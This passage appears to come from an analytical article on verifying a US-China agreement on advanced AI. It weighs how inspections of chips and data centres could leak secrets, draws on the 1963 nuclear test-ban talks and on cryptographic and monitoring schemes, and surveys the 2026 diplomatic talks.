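Harack and colleagues give an example from Iraq. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his security forces protected him and that foreign governments would use the information to attack his regime. To the outside world, his obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons.

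The problem is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, as Daley describes their work, ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how closely the technology is tied to ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who examine it may see valuable trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent system of inspections.

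Daley places AI between these cases. A large data centre is easy to see once inspectors know where it is, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask for chip counts, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. From this information, they could also learn how quickly the inspected country can gather computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and how its best AI company works.

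Even a simple chip count would show Washington how well its export controls had worked, and Beijing how much computing power American agencies use for secret projects, which company accounts don't reveal. An army that depends on AI would also not want the count to show an enemy which buildings to bomb.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

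Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would find at least one test 28% of the time, and seven would do so 55% of the time. Governments would still have to judge whether 55% was enough, based on how much harm a secret test would do and how much a cheat would fear being caught. Each extra inspection also gave the other side another opportunity to spy.

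The two countries never resolved this difference, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Daley thinks AI could make such disputes worse. A country that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence may not help, because they could find more violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. During the test-ban debate, opponents emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but would have been difficult and risky. Opponents of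 an AI agreement could likewise present any imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that verification is hopeless.

Daley's account of how the two sides would bargain is persuasive, but the outcome is not inevitable, since the Americans and Soviets later accepted intrusive inspections of missiles. Daley also admits that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading country expects a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI, it will have little reason to join an agreement, whatever the level of inspection.

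### Revealing less

The usual reply to this objection is that inspectors can check a claim without seeing everything behind it. In a cryptographic commitment, a country turns a document into a short code and hands over only the code. It can later reveal the document and prove that it is unchanged. China could commit to its whole chip register, with a separate code for each site. American inspectors could then choose a few sites at random, see only the entries for those sites, and visit the sites. China could not change the other entries afterwards.

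Checking only a sample would keep most of the locations secret, but it cannot show that the register includes every chip. Inspectors would still need the total for the balance, and the total is also sensitive.

Harack and colleagues want to use similar methods to check how countries use their chips. Devices in a data centre would produce codes for the chips' work. A separate data centre, which both sides helped build and secure, would then examine the real data and report only whether the work broke a rule. Harack and colleagues suggest that armies that want to hide where their chips are could put them in containers with sealed monitoring equipment and move them to undisclosed locations.

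MIRI's draft takes a simpler approach, replacing some physical access at sensitive sites with more automated monitoring. MIRI recognises that other countries may consider this unfair. The approach would also give a government an obvious reason to call a site sensitive.

All these schemes would require countries to trust the equipment. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could worry that it has secret functions. Monitoring devices can use older, simpler chips, which would make the devices easier for both sides to check or build together.

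Each side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, an aim Daley calls "filterability". The evidence that this can work is thin. Daley cites research that reduced the information disclosed in six limited verification tasks, but protecting a national AI programme against a hostile intelligence agency is a very different problem. No rule for inspectors can stop such an agency from combining a harmless-looking report with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data, or from storing the report for years and analysing it again with better AI.

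The risk is smaller where the rival already knows most of what an inspection would reveal. Epoch AI has published estimates of the chips at the largest American data centres, so a count there would give away less than a count at a military site. An agreement could start with the known sites, although these are the least likely to hide a secret project.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about advanced AI, but the reported terms of their agreement include no verification. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described discussions shortly before the September summit in Washington as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the summit to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, in addition to the new dialogue on superintelligence. *US, China agree on AI incident channel*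 (2026) reports that the next high-level exchange was due by November.

China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue, but its one-page statement gave few details, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

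On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported. A week later the talks were still due, and public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

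An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each government decides what to report through it, so a government secretly training a banned model would not report that.

Chinese officials have said little in public about inspections. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, which is compatible with almost any position on verification. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make relations more durable, but he was not discussing how to check promises about AI.

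Some prominent Chinese scholars have gone further. After a 2024 meeting in Venice, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Western scientists in a statement that Harack and colleagues cite as highlighting the need for AI verification. The three were not speaking for the Chinese government.

MIRI has sketched a gradual route from talks to a treaty. After setting up communication channels, the two governments would exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. They would also give notice of very large training runs. They would test inspection methods and negotiate binding limits only later.

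Daley would start the testing earlier. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, and AI is moving too fast to wait that long again. Daley suggests short exercises, perhaps unofficial at first, to find out what each method can detect and what information it gives away. A joint count of chips at one large data centre in each country would be a modest start. At Huawei's site in Horinger, for example, inspectors could replace an outside estimate of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e with an actual count.
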